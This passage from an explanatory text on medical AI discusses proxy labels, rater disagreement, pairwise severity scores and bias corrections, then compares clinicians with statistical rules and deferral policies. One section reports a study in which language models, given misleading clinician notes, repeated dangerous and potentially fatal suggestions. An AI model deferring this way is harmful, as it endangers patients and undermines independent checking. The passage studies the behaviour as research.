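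Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the model's key assumption. Suppose nurses 2 and 3 trained on the same ward and both believe that people who miss appointments can't be very ill. They will make the same mistakes about patients like C. Because they agree so often, the calculation will overestimate their accuracy and give less weight to nurse 1, who was right.

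The method also assumes that a true label exists, because an error rate has no meaning without a right answer. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a bone is broken, but doubtful when it is "How ill is the patient?", which the Glasgow consultants answered about their 60 cases. If one consultant cares more about blood pressure and another about the drugs maintaining it, neither is making an error. The method would still give every case a label and every consultant an error rate, and it would rate whoever held the minority view as inaccurate.

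When raters disagree, developers can use soft labels instead of choosing a single answer. If six of ten raters say "high need", the label is 0.6 rather than 1. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends this approach because majority voting hides the disagreement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar argument about test labels and notes that AUROC and other common measures have versions that accept probabilities as labels.

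Choosing between a majority label and a soft label can reverse a comparison between models. For the patient who divided the ten raters, suppose one model predicts 0.6 and another predicts 1. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0 against the majority label of 1, so the second model looks better. The errors are 0 and 0.16 against the soft label of 0.6, so the first looks better. Neither a soft label of 0.6 nor a low kappa shows why the raters disagreed, however.

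### Which of two patients is sicker

A doctor who can't decide whether a patient is a 6 or a 7 may find it easy to say which of two patients is sicker. Comparisons also avoid differences in how people use a scale. The Glasgow consultants used their grades very differently from one another, but they might still have put most pairs of patients in the same order.

To turn comparisons into a score, developers can assume that each patient i has an unknown severity s_i and that

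P(i judged sicker than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

If two patients have severities of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that a clinician picks the first as more severe is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal severities give 50%. The computer finds the severities that make the clinicians' answers most probable. If it calculates severity from facts in the record, it can also score patients whom nobody has compared.

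The formula uses only the difference between two severities, so severities of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The hospital can use such a score to find its five sickest patients, but not to tell whether any of them is sick enough to need a nurse.

*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) presents a severity score for sepsis built from pairwise comparisons. The method penalises a score for putting a pair in the wrong order. It also penalises sudden jumps, since sepsis usually develops gradually. The penalty for a jump is the square of the score's hourly rate of change, so a one-point rise has a penalty of 1 if it takes one hour and about 0.06 if it takes four.

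The researchers wanted a target that depends less on treatment than death or septic shock does. They showed the advantage of such a target with an invented flu that can kill through either a high temperature or a high white blood cell count. In the training data, doctors often treated patients with high temperatures, who then recovered, but never treated those with high white cell counts. The test data came from a hospital that did the opposite. A model trained to predict death had an AUROC of 0.51, no better than guessing, because it had learned that high temperatures were fairly safe, the same problem as in the asthma example. The two scores trained on comparisons had AUROCs of 0.98 and almost 1.

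However, the simulation ordered pairs with a rule that used the true signs of severity, so treatment could not affect the comparisons. Treatment may affect real doctors' comparisons. A doctor who has only seen asthma patients do well with pneumonia might rank them as less sick, for the same reason the model did.

For real patients, Dyagilev and Saria used the records of 16,234 adults in intensive care in Boston. They took their comparisons from a guideline that divides sepsis into stages, rather than from clinicians. They assumed that a patient in a later stage, such as septic shock, was sicker than one in an earlier stage, such as severe sepsis. The better of their scores ordered 95% of new pairs correctly, compared with 68% for APACHE II, a standard intensive care score. The new pairs came from the same guideline as the training pairs, which makes the result less impressive, as the researchers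 acknowledge.

Their other tests are more informative. For at least 70% of the 587 patients who went into septic shock, the average score was higher in the six hours before shock than in the six hours before that. The better score, which was learned from comparisons instead of outcomes, predicted shock about as well as a model trained to predict it directly (AUROC 0.88 versus 0.86).

The main difficulty is the number of comparisons clinicians would have to make. Even 200 patients form 19,900 possible pairs. Dyagilev and Saria trained on 12,000 pairs and say it would be unrealistic to get thousands from experts. They suggest active learning, in which the computer picks the pairs whose answers would improve the model most. Clinicians also need a precise question. "Which of these two is sicker?" and "Which of these two would gain more from a weekly call?" may have different answers, so a score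 fitted to one question can't be relied on for the other.

### Asking the patient

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Disadvantaged patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that their extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that the grade omits damage that radiologists haven't learned to look for. A model trained to reproduce the grades couldn't help us tell which explanation is right, because it would omit the same damage.

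Pierson and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a model to predict patients' own pain scores from their knee X-rays. In the slides *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan, one of the researchers, reports that disadvantaged patients had more pain than others with the same radiologist's grade, but that this gap was much smaller among patients with the same predicted pain. The model's predictions used only the X-rays, so he concludes that the source of much of the disadvantaged patients' extra pain was "in their knees all along".

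He compares this with the care-management program that used cost as a proxy for need, where the choice of label hid the illnesses of Black patients. In the radiology example, a different label revealed a problem that the experts' grades had missed. If developers had treated the radiologists' grades as the truth, they would have counted the new model's most useful predictions as errors.

Pain reports have their own biases. Two people with identical knees may report different pain scores because of their mood, their other illnesses or what they think a 7 means. If these differences are unrelated to anything in the X-ray, they act as random noise, which training on more patients can overcome. But an X-ray may contain clues about the patient, such as signs of the type of machine their clinic uses. A model could then learn that patients from that clinic report more pain and give them higher scores,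 whatever the state of their knees. Developers could check for this by comparing each person's two knees, since the person's mood and idea of a 7 are the same for both. If the model usually gives the more painful knee the higher score, it must be detecting something in the knee.

Patients' reports are especially useful for things patients know best, such as their pain or whether they can manage their own medicines. They are less useful for conditions people can't feel. H, whose failing kidneys haven't been diagnosed, might report only being a little tired. If the hospital posts a questionnaire, the labels will also leave out people who have stopped opening its letters, and C could well be one of them.

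### Marking answers instead of patients

Developers of language models also need labels for clinical judgement, because many health questions have no single correct answer. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include asking how long the pain has lasted and telling the user when to call an ambulance. A second language model then marks whether each answer meets each criterion.

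These criteria make judgement much more explicit than a frailty score does, and anyone can read them and object. Marking also takes little work once the criteria exist. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1, used as a grader, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. That makes it a fair substitute for one more physician, but it doesn't show that its marks are correct, because the physicians themselves often disagreed. As with the frailty scale, they agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones.

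The learning target here is the judged quality of an answer rather than what happens to a patient. The conversations in HealthBench come from simulated users, so nobody goes to hospital or stays at home because of an answer. An answer could meet every criterion and still be so long that a frightened person wouldn't finish reading it. To find out whether advice helps, researchers would have to follow the people who received it.

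The marks also apply only to the kinds of question in the test. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 questions from HealthBench and five other public datasets. Only 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. In addition, 4.6% mentioned that the patient was an older adult, and 0.6% included text copied from a medical record. The figure for older adults may be too low, because many people don't give their age when they ask a question.

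Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that these tests can't show whether models do worse on the missing topics. Most of the patients being considered for the hospital's five places have long-term illnesses and complicated records, so a high score on such a test would be little reason to let a language model choose between them.

### Correcting the labels statistically

New ratings cost money, so developers may prefer to correct the labels they have. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for diseases that get steadily worse and that doctors look for more often in some people than in others.

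The method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes how something moves between states that nobody can observe directly. The states are no disease, early disease and late disease, and patients can only move forwards. In each six-month period, a patient may get a test that reveals their current state. The chance of a test depends on that state and on characteristics such as having diabetes. The method uses the pattern of tests, results and stages at diagnosis to estimate how fast the disease progresses and how often each group gets tested.

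For each undiagnosed person in a less-tested group, it then estimates the probability that doctors would have found the disease if they had tested that person as often as people in the best-monitored group. The researchers use these probabilities to draw new labels for the undiagnosed people, leave existing diagnoses unchanged, and train an ordinary prediction model on the result.

The correction depends on the disease progressing at the same rate in everyone. Suppose that 10% of undiagnosed people with early disease progress to late disease in each period. If doctors test 10% of them each period, before any progress, they will catch 53% of cases at the early stage. If they test only 5%, they will catch 34%. But they would also catch 34% if they tested 10% and the disease progressed at 21% per period. The share of early diagnoses can therefore be the same whether doctors test a group too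 little or its disease progresses faster. The researchers assume equal progression, so they attribute the difference to testing.

In simulations that met all the assumptions, equal testing would have led to 34% more diagnoses in the less-tested group than an ordinary model predicted. Leaving the group out of the inputs, a common attempt at fairness, only reduced the error to 30%. The corrected model was off by about 1%.

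The researchers then deliberately violated the corrected model's assumptions. When the disease progressed somewhat faster in the less-tested group, the model overestimated that group's risk, and actual diagnoses were 10% below the prediction. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, diagnoses were 20% above the prediction. That was still better than the ordinary model, but the corrected model estimated that the disease progressed at a rate of 65% per period, when the true rate was 10%.

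Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people from UK Biobank, a large research database. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test in any six months, and women had about 30% lower odds than men. The model estimated that only 58% of people with the disease had a diagnosis after five years, which is in line with earlier British research.

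Among people without diabetes, there were 55% more cases than the ordinary model predicted, while the corrected model was off by 1%. But these cases included those that the hidden Markov model had added, so the result shows that the prediction model learned the corrected labels, not that the corrections were right. Testing a random sample of undiagnosed people for kidney disease would be a much better check of the corrections.

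The method takes little extra work if the hospital already records test results, including negative ones, and the stage at diagnosis. It doesn't work for a construct such as need, because no test ever reveals need.

### Naming the decision and the construct

The hospital can test its proposed target before training a model. It should first write down the decision (who gets one of five weekly-call places for the coming year) and the construct. "Need" is too vague a construct. Guerdan and colleagues point out that programmes like this one usually aim to reach people who would be at high risk without the intervention. The hospital could therefore define need as the chance that a patient's health will get seriously worse within a year under usual care without the calls. It should state that this definition leaves out how much the calls would help.

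Guerdan and colleagues list five ways a recorded label can differ from such a construct. One of them, measurement error, can affect any model. The other four arise when past decisions could have changed the outcome.

| Source of bias | What it means | Example from the extra-care programme |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the construct | Bills understate the need of people who can't easily get to the hospital |
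| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes in the data | Last year's calls prevented some emergencies, so the patients who got them look healthier |
| Selective labels | The data show each patient's outcome under only one decision | Nobody saw how last year's enrolled patients would have done without calls |
| Selection bias | Patients' characteristics influenced past decisions | Doctors referred people who kept their appointments, so the programme has little experience of patients like C |
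| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | Nurses enrolled people who sounded breathless on the telephone, and breathless people did worse |

The hospital can also use the list to decide which problems to prioritize. Only five patients a year get calls, so the hospital could leave them out of the training data and lose very little. Almost everyone else received usual care without calls, which is the situation in the definition. Measurement error affects all the remaining patients, so the hospital should focus most of its effort there.

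### Comparing who would be selected

The hospital can compare possible targets without building a model. It ranks last year's patients by the recorded value of each target and looks at who would have got the places. This applies the Oracle Test, since a perfect model would produce the same lists. The lists for the ten invented patients might look like this.

| Learning target | Patients with the five highest values |
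|---|---|
| Cost | A, B, D, E, H |
| Emergency visits | A, E, F, G, H |
| Recorded chronic conditions | A, B, C, F, G |

The choice of target makes no difference to A, who is on every list, or to I and J, who are on none. Staff should look into the other seven. D appears only under cost, because of a hip replacement. C is missing from two lists because C stayed away from the hospital, and H is missing from the last list because nobody had diagnosed the kidney disease. In a real hospital with thousands of patients, staff could review a sample of those who are on some lists but not others, and count how many patients on each list live far away, have missed appointments or belong to a minority group.

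Guerdan and colleagues recommend a related check called outcome cross-validation, in which developers train a model on one proxy and test it on the others. A model trained on chronic conditions that also predicts emergency visits well is more likely to reflect patients' actual health. But good results are weak evidence if all the proxies share a flaw. Costs, emergency visits and recorded diagnoses all depend on contact with the health system, so someone who avoids doctors may look healthy on all three.

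A sensitivity analysis shows how large such a flaw would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example, a woman with a need of 10 and access of 0.6 cost less than a man with a need of 7 and full access. She would cost less than him whenever her access was below 0.7. If staff think that people who live far away get 90% of the care they need, the hospital may be able to tolerate the error for patients like these two. If they think the share is closer to half, ranking by cost will put such patients in the wrong order.

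### Checking against a small sample

The hospital still needs some direct evidence of patients' need, such as the nurse's assessments of 200 patients suggested earlier. The nurse could visit or telephone each patient, speak to relatives, read the home-care reports and rate the patient's risk of serious decline if they get no extra help. A second nurse should independently rate some of the same patients to show how far the ratings can be trusted. Neither nurse should know the patient's cost or what happened later. The Norwegian frailty study is a useful example because it compared a quick rating with a better-informed one, but its doctor could see the later outcomes.

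The sample should include patients with low values on every proposed target, so that the hospital can find people whom all the targets miss. It should also include enough patients from the groups the hospital is worried about. Suppose the nurses compare distant and nearby patients with similar costs, and find that 60% of the distant patients and 30% of the nearby ones have high need. With 10 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −12 to 72 percentage points, so there might be no gap. With 50 in each group, it runs from about 11 to 49 points, which is enough to reject cost as an unbiased target.

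The hospital should decide in advance how large a gap in need it will accept between patients from different groups who have the same value on a target, because developers under pressure to finish tend to settle for the target they already have. Among the targets within that limit, it can choose the one whose highest-ranked patients are most often in high need. If no target passes, the hospital could combine two, as the manufacturer of the care-management program did with health and cost. It could also do without a model and have nurses telephone everyone on any of the lists.

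To learn who benefits from the calls, the hospital could give three places to the patients in greatest need and draw lots for the other two among the next ten, who are likely to be similar to one another. Comparing those who won a place with those who didn't would show what effect the calls have. With only two winners a year, a single hospital would need decades to get a clear answer, so several hospitals would have to run the same lottery and pool their results.

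## Whether clinicians or algorithms decide more accurately

Suppose the hospital has chosen a target and trained its model. The model gives C a low score, but the nurse who telephoned C thinks C needs one of the five places. The hospital could follow the model, follow the nurse, or find a rule for when to follow each. If it only wants to make as few mistakes as possible, it can look at about a century of research comparing clinicians with formulas.

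### Meehl's question

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to Recht's (2025) reconstruction in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl asked whether a clinician or an actuarial rule predicts the future more accurately when both work from the same fixed set of data and the decision has only a few possible outcomes. An actuarial rule bases its predictions on how often something happened to similar people in the past, so most machine-learning models count as actuarial. Meehl counted any informal process in a specialist's head as clinical judgement.

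These conditions greatly narrow the comparison between clinicians and algorithms. They exclude open-ended questions, such as what might be troubling a patient, for which Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable. The clinician and the algorithm had to have the same data, which could be of any kind, including a clinician's notes on a patient's facial expression. Their accuracy had to be averaged over many cases.

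Some psychologists thought that group frequencies couldn't be applied to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending, because what he does depends on the causes in his own life. But the epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued in 1952 that a doctor who chooses a treatment because it worked before is also generalising from a group, even if the group is only two or three patients. Meehl accepted that every case is unique, but came to a view closer to Hill's.

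### A century of comparisons

In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

Burgess also compared a version of this rule with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the rule predicted that a man would comply with his parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the rule had to classify everyone.

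By 1954, Meehl could count 16 to 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with actuarial ones, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better, according to a passage in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

Recht summarises two later meta-analyses, by Grove and colleagues (2000) and Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006). Grove's covers much more than medicine, while Ægisdóttir's covers only predictions by mental health practitioners. In *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed only studies that compared clinicians with models at predicting patients' outcomes, and reached a different result.

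| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues | 124 | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Colunga-Lozano and colleagues counted statistically significant differences, while Grove's team used the size of the difference. The 2024 review also compared how well models and clinicians ranked patients, and found a median AUROC of 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Only four studies compared calibration, and the models did better.

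The 2024 review probably reached a different result partly because doctors at the bedside often have information that the model lacks, which violates Meehl's condition that both have the same data. The evidence is also poor, because 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. The review gives little support to the idea that models routinely predict patients' outcomes more accurately than doctors, but it doesn't show that doctors are more accurate.

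In diagnosis, a doctor who calls a test result positive on slight suspicion will catch more disease and raise more false alarms than a rule with a higher threshold. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between rules and clinicians probably come from different thresholds. Which is preferable then depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

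### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that Meehl's conditions almost guarantee the result. His derivation uses a standard argument from decision theory.

Let x be the facts recorded about a patient, p the prediction, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Before the contest, the judge chooses a penalty S(p, y) for each combination of prediction and outcome. The judge then averages the penalties over all N patients.

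Because both sides have only the recorded facts, patients with the same x should get the same prediction. The judge can therefore sort the patients into groups with identical records. Let n_x be the number of patients in a group, p_x the prediction for that group, and q_x the share of its patients who have the event. The average penalty is then

Σ (n_x / N) × [q_x × S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) × S(p_x, 0)]

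where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The part in square brackets contains nothing about any individual. The best prediction for a group depends only on the penalty and on how often the event happens in that group, which is the kind of number an actuary works out.

With the Brier score, the penalty is (p − y)². Dropping the subscripts, the part in brackets becomes

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

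This error is smallest when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's rate. No forecaster can remove the remaining error, q(1 − q), without another fact that separates the patients.

Suppose 30% of the patients in a group have the event. Predicting 0.3 for each of them gives a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Suppose a doctor instead predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, depending on her mood. Her average prediction is right, but each prediction is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the score, for a total of 0.25. A formula avoids this added error because it gives identical records identical predictions.

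Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of how to score predictions also determines the best way to make them. He concludes that the contest favours formulas by design. A method based on averages unsurprisingly wins once everyone agrees to use machine-readable data and to judge by averages.

The mathematics is right, but it doesn't prove that any actual formula must beat clinicians. Nobody knows q_x until the outcomes are in, so a formula has to estimate it from past patients. The estimate will be poor if few of them resembled the current patient or if treatment has since changed. Recht himself points out that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. A clinician with a good sense of the rates could also match the formula, as clinicians did in nearly half of Grove's comparisons. Clinicians rarely did better than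 the formula, but that is an empirical finding. The derivation shows only that they couldn't have done better than the true rates.

### The broken leg

Meehl knew that clinicians sometimes notice things that a formula can't take into account. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he'll stay at home, but the table doesn't include injuries.

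The value of such knowledge depends on how often the clinician is right. Suppose ten patients have identical records and three will get worse. A nurse notices something about two of the ten and says both will get worse. The table below shows the Brier score for all ten patients in four situations.

| Prediction for the nurse's two patients | How many of the two get worse | Prediction for the others | Brier score |
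|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, ignoring the nurse | Any number | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 1 | Two | 0.125 | 0.09 |
| 1 | One | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | One | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the second row, one of the eight remaining patients gets worse, so the best prediction for each of them is 1/8, or 0.125. The squared errors are 0 for each of the nurse's two patients, 0.766 for the patient she missed and 0.016 for each of the other seven. They add up to 0.875, an average of about 0.09. Her knowledge has removed more than half of the error that was unavoidable according to the derivation, because she has in effect added a fact to x.

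In the third row, the nurse is right about only one patient. That is still better than chance, since only 30% of the group get worse, but treating her hunches as certain makes the predictions worse than ignoring them. In the last row, the hospital knows from experience that half of her hunches are right, so it gives each patient she picks a probability of 0.5. The score is slightly better than it would be without her.

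This is essentially Meehl's reply to clinicians who say that a case is different. He would count how often they are right when they say so, and the hospital should use what they say only if they do better than the table. Meehl writes that "always the actuary will have the final word," because the count decides whether the hospital listens to the clinicians.

Exceptions are rare and differ from one another, so the nurse's judgement about them is hard to measure. If she overrides the model ten times in a year and is right seven times, the 95% confidence interval for her true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. She may also be excellent at noticing that someone has stopped eating but poor at judging breathlessness, and ten cases are too few to assess each skill separately. A small hospital may never have enough cases to measure what Meehl proposed.

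### Testing whether doctors know more than the score

A clinician can be less accurate than a formula and still have useful information that the formula leaves out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this. They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, combines nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines say that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home.

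The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as an error if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes among those admitted, as a share of all bad outcomes | Patients without a bad outcome sent home |
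|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' decisions were correct less often than decisions based on three of the four cut-offs. But following the most accurate cut-off would have meant sending home more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome. The doctors were evidently willing to admit many people unnecessarily to avoid that, so their low accuracy reflects their priorities more than their knowledge.

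To find out what the doctors knew, the researchers matched patients who were identical on all nine facts. Suppose the doctors admitted one of two matched patients, who turned out to need an urgent procedure, and sent home the other, who recovered. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. If the doctors' choices reflected only the nine facts and luck, swaps like this would reduce errors as often as they increased them.

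Swapping the doctors' decisions within each of 1,000 matched pairs left the number of errors unchanged in 956 pairs, increased it in 42 and reduced it in 2. If the doctors had used only the nine facts, increases and reductions would have been equally likely, and such an uneven split would have been very unlikely. The doctors were therefore using other information, which no algorithm limited to those facts could have reproduced.

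The test can't show what the information was, and a model with the whole record might have had it too. The decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient in hospital is easier to treat urgently than one at home, whose bleeding might stop by itself and never be counted. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decided on procedures, and that they could see whether patients who went home came back. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

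*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same patients, found that doctors' decisions still helped to predict bad outcomes among patients with the same score, including scores just above and below the recommended cut-off. So when doctors departed from what the score implied, they weren't simply being erratic. However, a doctor who never calculated the score didn't really override it. A proper study of overrides would need to record that the doctor saw the recommendation, what she did instead and why.

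### Doctors' mistakes in testing for heart attacks

Doctors who have extra information can still use ordinary information badly. *Are We Over-Testing?* (Obermeyer and Mullainathan, 2018), an early draft of a study published in 2022, examines how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. The tests are expensive and sometimes risky, and most find nothing. The researchers used American Medicare claims and detailed records from one large hospital, and trained a model to predict which tested patients would later have a blocked artery opened with a stent or surgery.

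According to the draft, doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably very low. Among the 30% of tests with the lowest predicted risk, each year of life gained cost at least $150,000, compared with an average of about $120,000 for all tests. A common limit for good value is $100,000. Doctors also left some high-risk patients untested, and these patients had serious heart problems or died at high rates in the following weeks.

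The second finding is harder to establish because patients who weren't tested have no test result, which is the problem of selective labels again. In the draft's example, the doctors had seen each patient's electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, but the first model didn't include it. When the researchers added the tracings, the predicted benefit of testing the highest-risk untested patients fell by 25%, so part of what had seemed to be the doctors' mistake was due to information missing from the model.

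The researchers dealt with this using a method called contraction, which relies on differences between doctors. Some doctors tested similar patients more than twice as often as others, and in certain conditions, which doctor a patient saw was close to random. Suppose one doctor tests 20 of her 100 patients and finds four blockages, while another tests 10 of his 100 and finds two. The model can be used to remove the 10 patients with the lowest predicted risk from the first doctor's 20. If the remaining 10 include three blockages, the model has found one more than the second doctor with the same number of tests. Every patient in this comparison had a test, so nobody has to guess a missing result.

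The draft estimates that, with an algorithm, a hospital could reduce testing to the level of its low-testing doctors and still find 55% more heart attacks than those doctors did. Doctors who tested less skipped patients at every level of risk. They also seemed to put too much weight on age, sex and striking symptoms, and too little on complicated medical histories.

According to Grote and Buchholz in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, the published study came to the same general conclusion, that doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. They think the study is useful in practice mainly for ruling out bad policies. If a health system simply paid doctors to test less, it would lose useful tests along with wasteful ones. It is less clear what the system should do instead, apart from giving doctors the model's predictions.

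The comparison also assumes that patients at higher risk gain more from a test. That isn't true for someone who is likely to have a blockage but is too frail for surgery. The researchers therefore excluded patients who were in nursing homes or hospices or had conditions such as cancer or dementia, and the results don't apply to them. The model has an advantage on a narrow question with a recorded answer, which is the kind Meehl had in mind.

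### When the clinician and the AI confer

The studies above mostly compare clinicians and algorithms working separately. In the Toronto hospital and in several studies of surgeons, combining the two gave somewhat better predictions than either alone, because each caught cases the other missed. That advantage depends on the two making different mistakes, and they may start to make the same ones if either prediction influences the other.

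Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using language models and 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked 21 versions of eight models for a list of possible diagnoses, first from the case alone and then with notes from a clinician. One set was expert, and its list of diagnoses always included the right one. The other set imitated a clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. With both sets of notes, the researchers told the model to do its own analysis.

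The expert notes raised the models' chance of including the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the answer was in the notes. The misleading notes lowered that chance by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting lost none.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions from the misleading notes. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the suggestions that clinicians rated potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro on the high setting repeated 11%. The researchers ran each model 20 times per case and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half the runs. This reduced the average repetition rate for potentially fatal suggestions across the models from 32.1% to 5.3%.

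These simulations used prepared notes, and no doctor made a decision with a model's help, so the results can't show whether a doctor and a model together do better than the doctor alone. With expert notes, the share of simulations in which the model and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. A doctor who explains her theory to a model therefore learns less from its agreement than she may think. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the model answer before it is given the doctor's view, and record both answers.

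Testing whether combining clinicians and AI helps patients requires a trial that randomly assigns similar cases to clinicians alone, AI alone, or both together. Researchers need the AI-alone group to tell whether clinicians improve on the AI, and the clinician-alone group to tell whether the AI improves on clinicians. The CONCERN trial randomly assigned hospital units to show a warning icon or not, so it could test only whether the AI improved on clinicians. An AI-alone group would be hard to justify on those units, because it would leave patients' care to the icon alone.

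### Rules for handing over a case

Instead of combining two opinions on every patient, a hospital can let a model decide some cases and pass the rest to a clinician. This is called deferral. The hospital first collects past cases for which it has the model's prediction, a clinician's decision and the outcome. It scores both against the outcome, with a larger penalty for the more harmful kind of mistake. It then estimates, from the facts available at the start, how large a penalty each would get on a new patient of a given type. The model passes on the case if

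clinician's expected penalty + cost of the clinician's time < model's expected penalty

Suppose that for one type of patient the model makes 20 mistakes in every 100 cases and clinicians make 12. All mistakes are equally bad, and the hospital counts the time clinicians need to review 100 cases as equal to 5 mistakes. Clinicians therefore total 12 + 5 = 17, which is less than 20, so the model should defer to them. For another type of patient, the model makes 6 mistakes and clinicians make 5. With review time included, the clinicians' total is 10, so the model should decide, even though clinicians are slightly more accurate.

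Alur and colleagues built a simple version for the patients with bleeding. Many combinations of the nine facts occurred in only a handful of patients, so the researchers had little hope of learning where doctors did well for each combination separately. They instead used the facts and the score to divide patients into seven broader groups. They chose the groups so that short decision trees, with at most three questions in a row, were of little use for distinguishing between patients in the same group. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide. With three options for each of seven groups, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies.

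The policies were tested on 724 patients whose data hadn't been used to form the groups. One policy automatically admitted the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients, and left everyone else to the doctors. It gave the same results as the doctors alone, because they had admitted every patient in that group. Another policy automated 86% of decisions and left only one group to the doctors, the one where their judgement seemed most useful.

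For 1,000 similar patients, of whom 420 will have a bad outcome, the doctors would miss about 1 of the 420 and unnecessarily admit about 447 of the other 580. The largely automated policy would miss about 11 and unnecessarily admit about 311. It would avoid 136 unnecessary admissions but miss 10 more patients who will have a bad outcome. Guidelines say that a rule should catch at least 99% of bad outcomes, and this policy caught 97.4%, so Alur and colleagues warn against using it in practice. The figures may also overstate how well the policy performs, because the researchers chose the best policies using the same 724 patients on whom they measured the results.

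The doctors' extra information improved the predictions little on average. Adding their decisions to the predictions for all seven groups reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors may still know something real about a few patients without improving a score averaged over everyone, as in the case of the broken leg.

A model can also be uncertain because it is missing a fact that someone could easily find out. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave language models a third option, asking for one more piece of information. They showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each of 50 artificial cases, for a total of 200 situations. Three recent models, from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families, disagreed on what to do in 137 of them. Even with all the evidence, Qwen asked for more in half the cases, while Gemini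 made a diagnosis in 92%.

Qwen was the only model the researchers also tested with a simpler choice between deciding and abstaining. The extra option prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some that would have been right. No clinician took part, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have diagnosed the deferred cases more accurately than the model. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty may defer the same cases that clinicians find hard.

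### When the rule learns to trust the wrong party

All these methods compare the clinician and the model with a recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor proxy for what the hospital cares about, the comparison can favour whichever of the two decides worse.

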